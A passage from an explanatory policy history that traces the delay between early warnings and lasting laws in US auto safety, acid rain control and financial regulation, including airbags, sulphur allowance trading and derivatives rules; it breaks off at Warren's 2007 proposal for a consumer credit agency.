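Insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *State Farm* in 1983. The opinion counted about 60 rulemaking notices in the history of the requirement. The Court held that NHTSA had not adequately explained its decision, and that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags alone. The ruling established that an agency must justify withdrawing a rule as carefully as making one. NHTSA could still withdraw the standard if it gave adequate reasons, but a new president cannot undo a safety standard merely by announcing a change of policy.

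The Transportation Department issued a new version of the rule in 1984, after nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation, according to the Justice Department's brief in *Geier v. American Honda*. Carmakers had to fit passive restraints in a growing share of new cars from September 1986 and in all of them three years later. The Transportation Department promised to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts. Many states passed such laws, but too few of the laws met the department's conditions, so the requirement stood.

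Manufacturers could still choose automatic belts instead of airbags. Congress ended that choice in 1991, when several companies were already fitting airbags voluntarily. It required front airbags for both driver and passenger in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later, 29 years after the first proposal.

The industry's caution was partly justified. Early airbags killed some children and short adults in low-speed crashes, and NHTSA had to rewrite its tests to allow gentler inflation. But if the requirement had taken effect on its original schedule, engineers might have found those faults in the 1970s.

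### Did the agency give up on rules?

The fight over airbags was the longest of these. Mashaw and Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) treats it as part of a wider retreat, arguing that NHTSA had abandoned setting standards in favour of recalls, in which a manufacturer must repair a defective model. The book blames the legal environment more than pressure from carmakers.

Courts decided ten cases over the agency's rules between 1968 and 1978, and the agency lost six. Judges asked for real-world evidence that a new technology worked, which nobody could supply for equipment that was not yet on the road. The same courts were lenient on recalls. NHTSA only had to show that more than a handful of safety-related parts had failed. It did not have to explain why they failed or show that anyone had been injured. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million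 in 1976–1980.

This mattered for safety because defects cause few crashes. In a survey funded by Congress, vehicle condition accounted for 2.4 per cent of accidents. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, wrote that nobody knows whether the recall programme's benefits justify its costs. But one econometric study that Mashaw and Harfst cite found that recalling a model reduced accidents involving it by about 10 per cent.

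Cary Coglianese, a law professor, disputed the whole account before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He testified that NHTSA had continued to issue a substantial number of rules, that recalls had not increased after its defeats in court, and that judges had not struck down its rules unusually often. But his figures show a decline in final rule documents, from an average of 49 a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in 1977–1986.

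Mashaw and Harfst replied that most of the later documents changed little. In 2004 the agency could link only ten of its 43 active standards for cars and light trucks to lives saved. Standard 208 and six others, all dating from the early 1970s or before, accounted for 97.5 per cent of the lives that the agency credited to standards in 2002. Mashaw and Harfst's evidence for a slowdown in important rules is strong, because it comes from the agency itself. They are less convincing on the role of the courts, because by their own account the quiet years from 1987 to 2002 had several other causes, including White House cost reviews, unenthusiastic appointees, and John Dingell's control of the House committee that could have strengthened the law.

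Rulemaking picked up after 2000, mostly because Congress ordered specific rules, but NHTSA now tended to require equipment that manufacturers were already fitting. The process was still slow. The agency first asked in 1991 what standards electric vehicles might need and finished the resulting rule in 2010, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*. By December 2024, NHTSA had completed 38 of the 57 rules required by three transport laws passed since 2012, according to a congressional count cited in Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*.

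### How much safer did the rules make driving?

In 1966, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads, or more than 5.5 for every 100 million miles travelled, according to *As Auto Safety Agency Turns 40, Challenges Remain* (Claybrook, 2006). By 2024 the rate was about 1.2.

Regulation explains only part of that drop. The death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell from 4.57 in 1966 to 1.25 in 2002. NHTSA estimated in a 2004 study that without the safety technologies introduced since 1960, the rate would still have fallen to 2.18, for reasons that include changes in behaviour, roads and population.

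Mashaw and Harfst therefore attribute nearly three-quarters of the decline to other causes. By the same estimates, the technologies made the 2002 rate 43 per cent lower than it would have been without them. Both figures are correct, so critics of regulation can cite the first and supporters the second.

The number of these lives saved by the rules is harder to estimate. NHTSA estimated that safety technologies saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002, and it credited carmakers' voluntary improvements with only 44,483 of them. Mashaw and Harfst object that all 18 passenger-car technologies the agency tied to a standard had appeared before that standard took effect, and that 14 were already in at least half of new cars. They concede that nine of the 14 came under the first standards, which Congress had deliberately based on existing standards. Some manufacturers may also have fitted equipment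 early because they expected a rule. The rules probably brought safety features to the rest of the market sooner, but it is unclear how much sooner.

State laws also complicate the answer. NHTSA estimated that seat belts saved 14,570 lives in 2002 and airbags saved 2,473. Many older cars still had no airbags, but the gap is large given how much of the agency's time airbags had taken up. NHTSA attributed its largest gains to laws requiring people to wear seat belts.

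### Automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a driver fails to respond to an imminent collision. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, that they would fit it to nearly all their vehicles. A rule requiring it followed eight years later. The IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the carmakers met the last target of their pledge in 2026.

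The pledge set a low bar. A system could qualify if it slowed a car by 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour. Congress ordered a binding standard in November 2021. NHTSA proposed one in June 2023 and finished it in May 2024, according to its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). New vehicles would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The agency expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

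Manufacturers sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month at the government's request. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA cites early tests in which 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the announcement's headline describes the extension as done.

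The dispute fits Mashaw and Harfst's account. Carmakers accepted automatic braking when they could decide how quickly to adopt it and went to court when the agency asked for more than their systems could reliably do. If the new date holds, the requirement will take effect ten years after Congress ordered it.

### The four dates

The four dates concern crash injuries. Other statutes cover exhaust emissions, which political scientists have used to study how rival coalitions contest a policy over many years.

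The 1966 Act has proved durable. After eleven changes of president and many lawsuits, manufacturers must still meet federal standards and notify owners of defects. Congress removed the requirement for one device in 1974 but left the agency's basic powers alone. The most serious attack was the Reagan administration's attempt to drop the passive restraint requirement, which failed in court. That attempt targeted only one standard, and the Act has never faced a repeal campaign on the scale of the tobacco companies' fight against FDA authority.

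The first-rule date is that of Wisconsin's seat belt law because a rule at any level of government counts. If only federal rules on the design of cars sold to the public counted, the date would also be 1966.

| Date | Year | Event | Years since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning date | 1942 | DeHaven shows that people can survive violent impacts | – |
| Advocacy date | 1956 | Roberts opens House hearings on traffic safety | 14 |
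| First-rule date | 1961 | Wisconsin requires seat belts in new cars | 5 |
| Durable-law date | 1966 | Congress passes the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | 5 |

The durable law came 10 years after the advocacy date and 24 years after the warning date. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars and light trucks 32 years after the law.

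## How long did it take to control acid rain?

In October 1967, the Swedish scientist Svante Odén warned newspaper readers that rain over Europe was becoming more acidic. For most of the 1980s, the US Congress funded research while its leaders kept bills to control acid rain from a vote. Congress passed a law to curb it in 1990, 23 years after Odén's warning. West Germany set binding limits less than two years after the public became alarmed.

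### Acid that crosses borders

When a power station burns coal, sulphur in the coal leaves the chimney as sulphur dioxide, along with nitrogen oxides. In the atmosphere these gases react to form sulphuric and nitric acid, which fall in rain and snow or as dry particles, sometimes hundreds of miles downwind. Where soil and rock cannot neutralise the acid, lakes and rivers become acidic and fish die. On the pH scale, which measures acidity, each step down means ten times as much acid. Clean rain has a pH of about 5.6. Rain and snow collected from 1964 at Hubbard Brook, a forest in New Hampshire, had a pH between 4.03 and 4.19, according to EBSCO's *Acid Rain Changes Lake and Riverine Ecology*. That is about 25 to 37 times as acidic as clean rain.

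Earlier clean-air rules made acid rain worse. In the 1970s, American utilities had to reduce sulphur dioxide in the air around their plants. They did so by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high, which spread the gas over distant states (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*).

Distance also made the politics harder. People in Ohio or England would pay for cleaner power, while much of the benefit would go to people in New York's Adirondack mountains or in Norway. Crandall (1984), in *Acid test for Congress*, predicted that lawmakers probably wouldn't vote to pay for relieving someone else's problem.

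### Odén's warning

The chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in the nineteenth century. India Environment Portal's *Early signals* reports that acid in the city's air faded textiles and corroded metal, and that tall chimneys partly cleaned the air by sending the pollution elsewhere. In 1881 Norwegian scientists blamed dirty snow on a town or industrial district in England. By 1959 the Norwegian researcher Alf Dannevig had linked the acidity of lakes to that of rain.

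Odén turned these scattered observations into an international issue. He used about 15 years of measurements from a European network of stations to show that rain was becoming more acidic, and he linked the change to sulphur emissions and to acid rivers in Sweden. He published his newspaper article on 24 October 1967, spoke at a scientific seminar six days later, and followed with a full report, *Nederbördens och luftens försurning* (Odén, 1968).

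Sweden raised the matter that December at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly Western industrial countries. Delegates thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. According to IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute's *Acid Rain* (2018), a Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, finally won them over by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. Eleven countries then joined a study that confirmed in 1977 that they were measurably polluting each other's air.

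The ecologist Gene Likens began testing rain in New Hampshire in 1963 and was surprised by how acidic it was. After moving to Cornell University, he found similar rain in New York, which gave him his first clue that the problem might be regional, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Acid Rain and Our Ecosystem*. In 1974, he and Herbert Bormann described acid rain in the journal *Science* as a serious regional environmental problem.

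### Ten years of research by law

Congress did not address acid rain when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. It tightened standards for new coal plants but left most old ones lightly controlled, which encouraged utilities to keep the old plants running. *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998) reports that by 1985, units that did not meet the 1971 standard for new plants produced 83 per cent of power-plant sulphur dioxide. Any large cut would therefore have to come from old plants, and many of the dirtiest were in the Midwest.

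After 1977, environmental groups, north-eastern states and Canada began to press for action on acid rain. President Carter called it a major global environmental problem in August 1979. But in *Memorandum From the President on the Acid Rain Research Program*, Carter (1979) told his agencies that they did not know enough to choose the right controls. He ordered a research programme.

Congress expanded the programme in June 1980. Under the Acid Precipitation Act, reprinted in the U.S. Code (1994), agencies had ten years to identify the causes and effects of acid rain and ways to limit it. The Act expressly granted no new regulatory authority. By the end of 1990 the programme had spent about $600 million.

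Scientists still had open questions in 1980, especially about forests, but the programme gave opponents of controls a reason to wait. The Reagan administration roughly doubled the programme's planned budget between 1984 and 1985 while resisting limits on emissions. In March 1986 it promised more consultation with Canada and set aside $700 million for research into cleaner ways of burning coal, according to the Reagan Library (1986).

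Accounts differ on whether the findings helped produce the eventual law. The IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute report credits them with making far-reaching controls possible. Joskow and Schmalensee write that they had no visible effect on the 1990 debates. The dates support the second view, because the White House announced its plan in June 1989, before the ten years were up. Schmalensee also had first-hand knowledge because he helped prepare that plan.

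### Why the bills of the 1980s failed

Most of the acid rain bills of the 1980s would have cut sulphur dioxide by 6 to 12 million tons a year, from a national total of about 26 million in 1980. The main dispute was over who would pay. Midwestern states, which faced the largest bills, wanted a nationwide tax on electricity. Western and north-eastern states refused to share the cost. Environmental Law Reporter (1984) noted that states that mined high-sulphur coal wanted to stop utilities from switching to cleaner western coal. They preferred scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from chimney gas, because plants could then keep burning local coal.

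Two Democratic leaders kept these bills from a vote. John Dingell of Michigan, who became chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 1981, feared that any clean-air bill would also tighten limits on car exhaust, so he blocked them all. In April 1986, Representative Gerry Sikorski introduced a bipartisan acid rain bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bipartisan Acid Rain Control Bill Introduced in House*. It eventually had 171 co-sponsors but never got a vote in Dingell's full committee, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Acid Rain Control*.

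In the Senate, the obstacle was the Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, whose state of West Virginia mined and burned high-sulphur coal. In late 1987 a committee approved a bill by George Mitchell of Maine to cut emissions by 12 million tons. Byrd refused to bring it to the floor, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Acid Rain* (1988). In February 1988 Henry Waxman, who later sponsored the tobacco law, gave his own clean-air bill a 50-50 chance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Politics Bars Acid Rain Progress, Meeting Told*. That year's effort had collapsed by October. Any bill that passed would have gone to President Reagan, who opposed environmental regulation in general.

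New York passed its own State Acid Deposition Control Act in 1984, before Congress acted, but the state could not regulate power plants in Ohio.

### The allowance market

George H. W. Bush won the 1988 election after promising to be "the Environmental President", and Mitchell replaced Byrd as Senate leader. Bush had also promised to look to markets for solutions. His staff drew on a proposal by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, to let power companies trade the right to pollute.

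The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 capped sulphur dioxide from power plants at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000 the cap covered nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the mainland United States, with some extra permits during the first decade.

The government issued permits called allowances, each for one ton of emissions, and gave almost all of them to utilities free. Monitors recorded each plant's emissions continuously, and after each year ended the owner had to hand in enough allowances to cover them. Owners who fell short paid $2,000 for each missing ton and had to make further cuts later. Owners could sell spare allowances or save them for later years.

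For example, suppose that before the law two plants each burned fuel containing 12 trillion British thermal units of heat a year. The basic first-phase formula allowed 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million units, so each plant would receive 15,000 allowances. If each emits 20,000 tons, together they must cut 10,000 tons. Plant A can switch to cleaner coal at $200 for each ton it cuts, but Plant B needs equipment that costs $600 a ton.

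| | Each plant cuts 5,000 tons | Plant A cuts 10,000 tons and sells 5,000 allowances at $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A's net cost | $1 million | $0 |
| Plant B's cost | $3 million | $2 million |
| Total cost | $4 million | $2 million |
| Total emissions | 30,000 tons | 30,000 tons |

Both owners gain from the trade, and total emissions stay the same. Plant A would still be the cheaper place to cut emissions if Congress had given Plant B more allowances. Congress could therefore use free allowances to win votes without raising the cap.

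Members of Congress wrote about 30 provisions for dividing up the second-phase allowances, which analysts expected to be worth about $5 billion a year. A final clause scaled most allocations down to fit the total, so a favour to one utility came at the expense of others. Congress also gave extra allowances to utilities that installed scrubbers, which helped mines that produced high-sulphur coal.

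Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012) argue in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* that free allowances were critical to winning over Midwestern power companies and their representatives, or at least softening their opposition. But Joskow and Schmalensee found that the states that produced and burned high-sulphur coal received fewer allowances in the final allocation than plausible simpler formulas would have given them. Byrd's amendment to give generous aid to miners who lost their jobs also failed, by one vote.

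Those states had lost political strength as well as allowances. Employment in eastern coal mines had fallen from about 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990, and public support for environmental protection had grown. Dingell still chaired his committee, but the president and the Senate leader now wanted a law. Trading lowered the expected cost of a law and made it easier for a Republican president to propose one. Trading probably would not have been enough if Reagan had still been president and Byrd had still led the Senate. The Senate passed its version by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21, and Bush signed the final law in November 1990.

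### Europe's treaties and West Germany's turn

European governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979, eleven years before the American law. The convention grew partly out of Cold War talks on European security in 1975, where the Eastern and Western blocs could agree only on cooperation over airborne pollution, according to Semb's *Sulphur dioxide*. It committed its members to investigate the problem, share data and reduce harmful emissions as far as possible, but set no figure for the reduction. It later served as a model for other agreements, including the ozone treaty.

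Britain, a major source of the pollution reaching Scandinavia, resisted controls. A 1977 editorial in *Nature* called acid rain a million-dollar problem with a billion-dollar solution, comparing the value of the fish with the cost of cleaning chimney gas. In 1980, Norway finished an eight-year research programme that linked the loss of fish to sulphur from abroad. At a Royal Society meeting that year, a senior member replied that any important result by a non-British scientist "must be confirmed". The British coal and electricity industries then funded another study with Norwegian and Swedish scientists from 1984 to 1990, which left the main conclusions unchanged. As in the United States, governments might have acted during the years spent on research.

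West Germany changed course out of concern for its own forests. Around 1980, Bernhard Ulrich and colleagues at the University of Göttingen warned that sulphur was changing forest soils and releasing harmful aluminium. In November 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* began a series on dying forests. In March 1983 the government's environmental advisers told parliament that coal plants emitting more than 400 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of gas should already have had scrubbers. In June the government issued an ordinance that set this limit for large plants and gave operators of existing ones deadlines to comply or close.

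West Germans would breathe cleaner air and, they hoped, save their own trees, so those who paid also stood to benefit. The government could act under a 1974 pollution law without passing a new one, and the technology for cleaning chimney gas already existed.

The scientific case for cutting emissions was weaker for forests than for Scandinavian lakes. The advisers doubted that sulphur explained the forest damage and cautioned that cutting emissions might not stop it. Norwegian researchers had found no effect on forest growth. The advisers still supported controls as part of a long-term strategy, but public fear about the forests probably explains the timing of Germany's limits. Those limits took 16 years, counting from Odén's warning instead of the 1981 alarm.

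West Germany's change of position helped bring about the first treaty with a target. In the 1985 Helsinki protocol, governments promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign. Czechoslovakia signed even though, according to the Czech scientist Bedrich Moldan, it clearly could not meet the target. Its emissions fell by almost 90 per cent in the decade after the communist government collapsed in 1989.

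### Cleaner air, at a lower cost than expected

In the United States, power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004. Their emissions fell to the legal cap in 2007 and to 5.1 million tons in 2010. Europe's emissions have fallen by more than 80 per cent since about 1980.

The American cuts cost much less than expected. In 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the trading programme would cost $6.1 billion in 2010, but by 1998 two research groups had lowered the forecast to between $1.1 billion and $1.7 billion. Estimates of the saving over conventional rules range from 15 to 90 per cent, because the studies used different conventional rules for comparison and covered different parts of the programme.

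Railway deregulation, along with trading, helped to cut emissions. Mostly completed in 1980, it had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana cheaper to ship. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emission cuts to this change. They also accept that cheaper coal would have lowered the cost of complying with conventional rules, unless those rules had required scrubbers everywhere.

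The programme's estimated benefits are $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 per cent of the benefits come from better human health, because sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that damage people's lungs and hearts. Congress had acted mainly to protect lakes and forests, which recover from acid slowly, but one study found that ecosystem recovery in the Adirondacks alone justified the programme's cost.

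### The cap outlasted the market

The new evidence on fine particles supported deeper cuts, but the 1990 law did not let the EPA lower the cap. President George W. Bush asked Congress for a tighter cap in 2002, but the bill failed in committee in 2005. The EPA then tried to use its existing powers. Its 2005 Clean Air Interstate Rule aimed to cut sulphur dioxide emissions to 70 per cent below their 2003 level while keeping national trading of allowances. Companies expected allowances to become scarce, and the price briefly rose above $1,200 a ton.

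North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued the EPA over the rule. The Clean Air Act requires each state to stop pollution that prevents another state from meeting air standards, but a company that buys allowances from far away instead of cutting its own emissions may leave its downwind neighbours no better off. In July 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the rule, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The court later let the rule stay in force while the EPA wrote a replacement.

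The replacement rule, issued in 2011, set separate limits for each state and restricted trade between them. Utilities could not use national allowances to meet these limits, so the allowances lost nearly all their value. At the EPA's 2012 auction they sold for 56 cents. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2014.

Emissions kept falling as the market collapsed. In April 2025 President Trump exempted dozens of coal plants for two years from tighter 2024 limits on mercury and other metals, but this did not change the 1990 sulphur cap.

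The 1990 law counts as durable because its cap and monitoring requirements survived changes of government and the court fight over national trading. But opponents in that fight challenged a later rule rather than the cap, so the law has been tested less directly than the Tobacco Control Act.

### The four dates

The advocacy date, 1979, is the least certain of the four. Carter asked only for research rather than binding rules, but by then environmental groups, north-eastern states and Canada had made acid rain an issue for the White House. Counting from 1977 instead would add two years. The first-rule date is that of New York's law, and counting only federal rules would move it to 1990.

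| Date | Year | Event | Years since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning date | 1967 | Odén links acid rain in Europe to sulphur emissions | – |
| Advocacy date | 1979 | Carter makes the first federal commitment on acid rain | 12 |
| First-rule date | 1984 | New York passes its acid rain law | 5 |
| Durable-law date | 1990 | Congress caps sulphur dioxide from power plants | 6 |

The durable law came 11 years after the advocacy date and 23 years after the warning date. The national cap took effect ten years after the law.

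## How long did financial regulation take?

Congress built American financial regulation in pieces, each after a different kind of failure, so it has no single starting point and its three regimes are counted separately. The rules for securities (shares and bonds) and bank deposits became law 21 years after the advocacy date. The rules for privately traded derivatives took 16 years, and the agency for consumer credit took 3. Each law passed during or soon after a crisis. Legal scholars such as Roberta Romano and John Coffee disagree about whether crises produce good financial laws, but in all three cases much of the content existed before Congress was ready to pass it.

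### From the panic of 1907 to the Pujo inquiry

The panic of 1907 is a better warning date for financial regulation than those of 1873 and 1893, which also ruined depositors, because it led to official inquiries into banks and stock exchanges. After speculators failed to corner the shares of a copper company that October, New Yorkers rushed to withdraw money from trust companies linked to the speculators. Trust companies took deposits much as banks did but kept less cash in reserve. The United States had no central bank, so the financier J. P. Morgan organised a rescue.

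Kansas set the first binding rule on selling securities in 1911, after its bank commissioner, Joseph Dolley, complained that salesmen were cheating farmers with worthless shares. A company had to describe its business to the commissioner and get a permit before selling shares in the state. He could refuse the permit if he thought the offer was unfair to investors. The Supreme Court upheld laws of this kind in 1917, and by 1933 every state except Nevada had one. Sellers could avoid these laws by mailing their offers from another state.

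Congress began its own inquiry in 1912. A House subcommittee under Arsène Pujo of Louisiana investigated whether a "money trust" of New York bankers controlled the country's credit. The subcommittee reported in February 1913 that the partners and directors of a few New York banks held 341 directorships in 112 companies. It also proposed federal rules for stock exchanges, including fuller disclosure by the companies whose shares traded on them.

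Congress created a central bank in 1913 and limited shared directorships in 1914, but a bill to regulate the stock exchanges failed that year, as did several later bills on new issues of shares. During the boom of the 1920s, few voters saw a reason to interfere.

### 150 bills for deposit insurance

Deposit insurance, in which banks pay into a fund that repays depositors when a bank collapses, had an even longer history of failure. According to the official history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the national fund, members of Congress made 150 proposals for insuring or guaranteeing deposits between 1886 and 1933.

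States had tried deposit insurance first. New York adopted a plan in 1829, and 13 other states had followed by 1917. Most of the plans proved unworkable, and the last had closed by early 1930. A state fund covered only local banks, so a bad harvest or a fall in land prices could make many of its members fail together. Opponents of a national scheme could cite a century of evidence. They could also cite Canada, where large banks spread their risks through branches across the country and no bank failed in the early 1930s.

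American banks failed in large numbers even before the Depression. There were 5,711 suspensions from 1921 to 1929, according to the FDIC, but depositors' annual losses never exceeded 0.23 per cent of all commercial bank deposits. In 1933 alone, 4,000 banks suspended business and depositors lost $540 million, or 2.15 per cent of deposits.

President Roosevelt, his Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee all opposed deposit insurance because they thought it would cost too much and subsidise badly run banks. The FDIC credits public opinion with persuading Congress to create it despite these objections in June 1933. *The Origins of Federal Deposit Insurance*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that the traditional supporters of insurance were at their weakest in 1933 after repeated defeats. They won because the banking collapse made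 ordinary voters care about what had been a fight among interest groups.

That explanation fits the timing better than the idea that lobbying gradually wore down resistance. Over 47 years of bills, supporters made little progress in Congress until 1932, during the Depression, when the House passed one for the first time.

### The acts of 1933 and 1934

Share prices crashed in October 1929 and by July 1932 had fallen almost 90 per cent from their peak. Senate hearings led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora then showed the public more of what had gone on during the boom. National City Bank's securities arm, for example, had sold customers Peruvian bonds without passing on its staff's warnings about Peru's credit.

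In April 1933 three lawyers, James Landis, Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran, drafted most of the Securities Act within days. They could work fast because they drew on a British companies law and two decades of state experience. Roosevelt signed the act in May. It required companies to register new public offerings with the federal government and disclose their finances, and it let investors sue over false statements.

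The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended disclosure requirements to companies whose shares already traded on exchanges. It also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce this act and the Securities Act of 1933, and to oversee the exchanges. Unlike Kansas's commissioner, the SEC could not block an offering just because it was a bad investment. Congress had chosen to require disclosure, which was a weaker method than Kansas's but now applied to the whole country.

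The Banking Act of June 1933 created the FDIC and separated commercial banking (taking deposits and making loans) from investment banking (issuing and dealing in securities). This separation, usually known as Glass-Steagall after the act's sponsors, lasted 66 years. The Federal Reserve began to loosen it in 1987 by letting banks' affiliates earn a small share of their revenue from securities business. In November 1999 the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act repealed the sections that kept banks and securities firms under separate ownership.

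A law can pass the durability test for decades and still disappear later. In 1980, a historian would have had good grounds to call Glass-Steagall durable, because it had survived many changes of government and a long campaign by banks to weaken it.

Securities disclosure and deposit insurance have lasted longer, though the SEC's legal position has changed. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that let Congress protect members of independent commissions from dismissal. A president can now probably replace SEC commissioners who disagree with him, but companies still have the same duties to register and disclose.

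### The derivatives warning of 1994

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Suppose a company has a $100 million loan at a variable interest rate and fears that rates will rise. It agrees with a bank to pay a fixed 5 per cent a year on $100 million and to receive the variable rate in return. If the variable rate rises to 7 per cent, the bank owes the company a net $2 million a year. This contract is called an interest rate swap, and its "notional" amount is $100 million, although much less money is at stake.

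The company is protected only if the bank can pay. The bank has usually made offsetting contracts with other dealers, so its failure could cause them losses too. Futures exchanges manage this risk by using a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. Swaps were "over-the-counter" contracts, arranged privately between the two parties, and in the 1990s most had no clearing house.

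In May 1994 GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, asked Congress to require federal regulation of all the major derivatives dealers. Its head told a House subcommittee in *Financial Derivatives* (Bowsher, 1994) that 15 closely connected dealers handled much of the American market. If one failed suddenly, it could endanger the others and lead to a taxpayer-funded rescue. Bowsher was particularly concerned about affiliates of securities firms and insurance companies. No federal agency oversaw the insurers' affiliates, and insurers' use of derivatives had doubled in two years.

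In June GAO testified on a House bill that would have made regulators set consistent standards for capital, disclosure and examinations, but the bill did not become law. GAO's web page for *Financial Derivatives* (1994) now lists the main recommendation to Congress as "Closed – Not Implemented". Six large securities firms adopted a voluntary framework in 1995, and GAO explains that this, in the absence of a market catastrophe, "replaced the urgency for congressional action".

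### Born's proposal and the exemption of 2000

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures exchanges, exempted most swaps from its rules in January 1993, except for its bans on fraud and manipulation. It reconsidered the exemption under Brooksley Born, who became its chair in 1996. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), the CFTC asked the public whether dealers should have to register, hold enough capital, keep records and report their trades, and whether the commission should change its approach to clearing. The main types of swap and interest rate option had reached $28.7 trillion in notional value, about two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. The commission estimated their market value at about 3 per cent of that, or $860 billion.

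The document proposed no rules, left the existing exemptions in force and promised that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts. Even so, the heads of three more powerful bodies, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC, objected on the day of its release. Their *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had authority over the market.

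They had a serious legal argument. American law generally required futures to trade on an exchange. If a court decided that some swaps were really futures, a party losing money on a swap might refuse to pay by arguing that the contract was illegal. Even asking whether the CFTC should regulate swaps could therefore make trillions of dollars in contracts look less secure. Congress could have removed this doubt by declaring the contracts valid while still regulating the dealers, but the Treasury proposed a bill to restrain the CFTC. Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, warned senators in July that the bill would stop her agency from acting in the market.

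Two months later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together banks and securities firms, which put about $3.6 billion into the fund. The episode showed that Bowsher's concern about linked dealers was realistic. But private firms bore the cost and markets recovered, and in October Congress barred the CFTC from issuing new swap rules for six months.

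Born left office in 1999. According to Greenberger (2010), who had run the CFTC division responsible for her proposal, a group of senior regulators then recommended deregulating swaps. Congress did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, six years after GAO had asked for binding rules. The act exempted most swaps between large institutions from federal regulation and preempted state gambling laws that might have made some of them illegal.

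### What 2008 changed

American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, had sold credit default swaps through an affiliate, promising to pay buyers if borrowers defaulted. Unlike an insurer, the affiliate did not have to hold reserves to cover these promises. The swaps covered hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, including securities backed by risky mortgages. When those securities lost value in 2008, AIG's customers demanded more collateral than it could raise. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion on 16 September, and the government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion.

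AIG's derivatives business was the type of insurance affiliate that Bowsher had described 14 years earlier. (A federal regulator of savings banks had since become responsible for overseeing the whole group, but it did little to limit the swaps.)

Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC in 2010, said that derivatives had played a central role in the crisis, though he acknowledged many other causes. Born (2013) also blamed decades of deregulation and poor management at financial firms. Both had a stake in these explanations, since Gensler wanted new powers for his agency and Born had fought for similar ones. Bad mortgages and heavy borrowing by banks would probably have caused a severe crisis even without swaps. Capital and reporting requirements might still have limited how much protection AIG sold, or at least shown regulators what it was doing.

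In July 2010 President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, whose Title VII covers derivatives. Dealers must register and hold capital, and standardised swaps must go through a clearing house and trade on an organised platform. Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2012) describes an exception for firms that use derivatives to hedge ordinary business risks, though their trades must still be reported. The CFTC had raised most of these requirements as questions in its 1998 document. Three of the country's most senior financial officials opposed the ideas that year, and it was because of the financial crisis that they later won enough votes in Congress.

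### An agency for consumer credit

Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a new federal agency in the summer of 2007. In *Unsafe at Any Rate*, whose title echoes Nader's book on cars, she wrote that nobody could sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but lenders could sell a mortgage with the same chance of putting a family out of its home.

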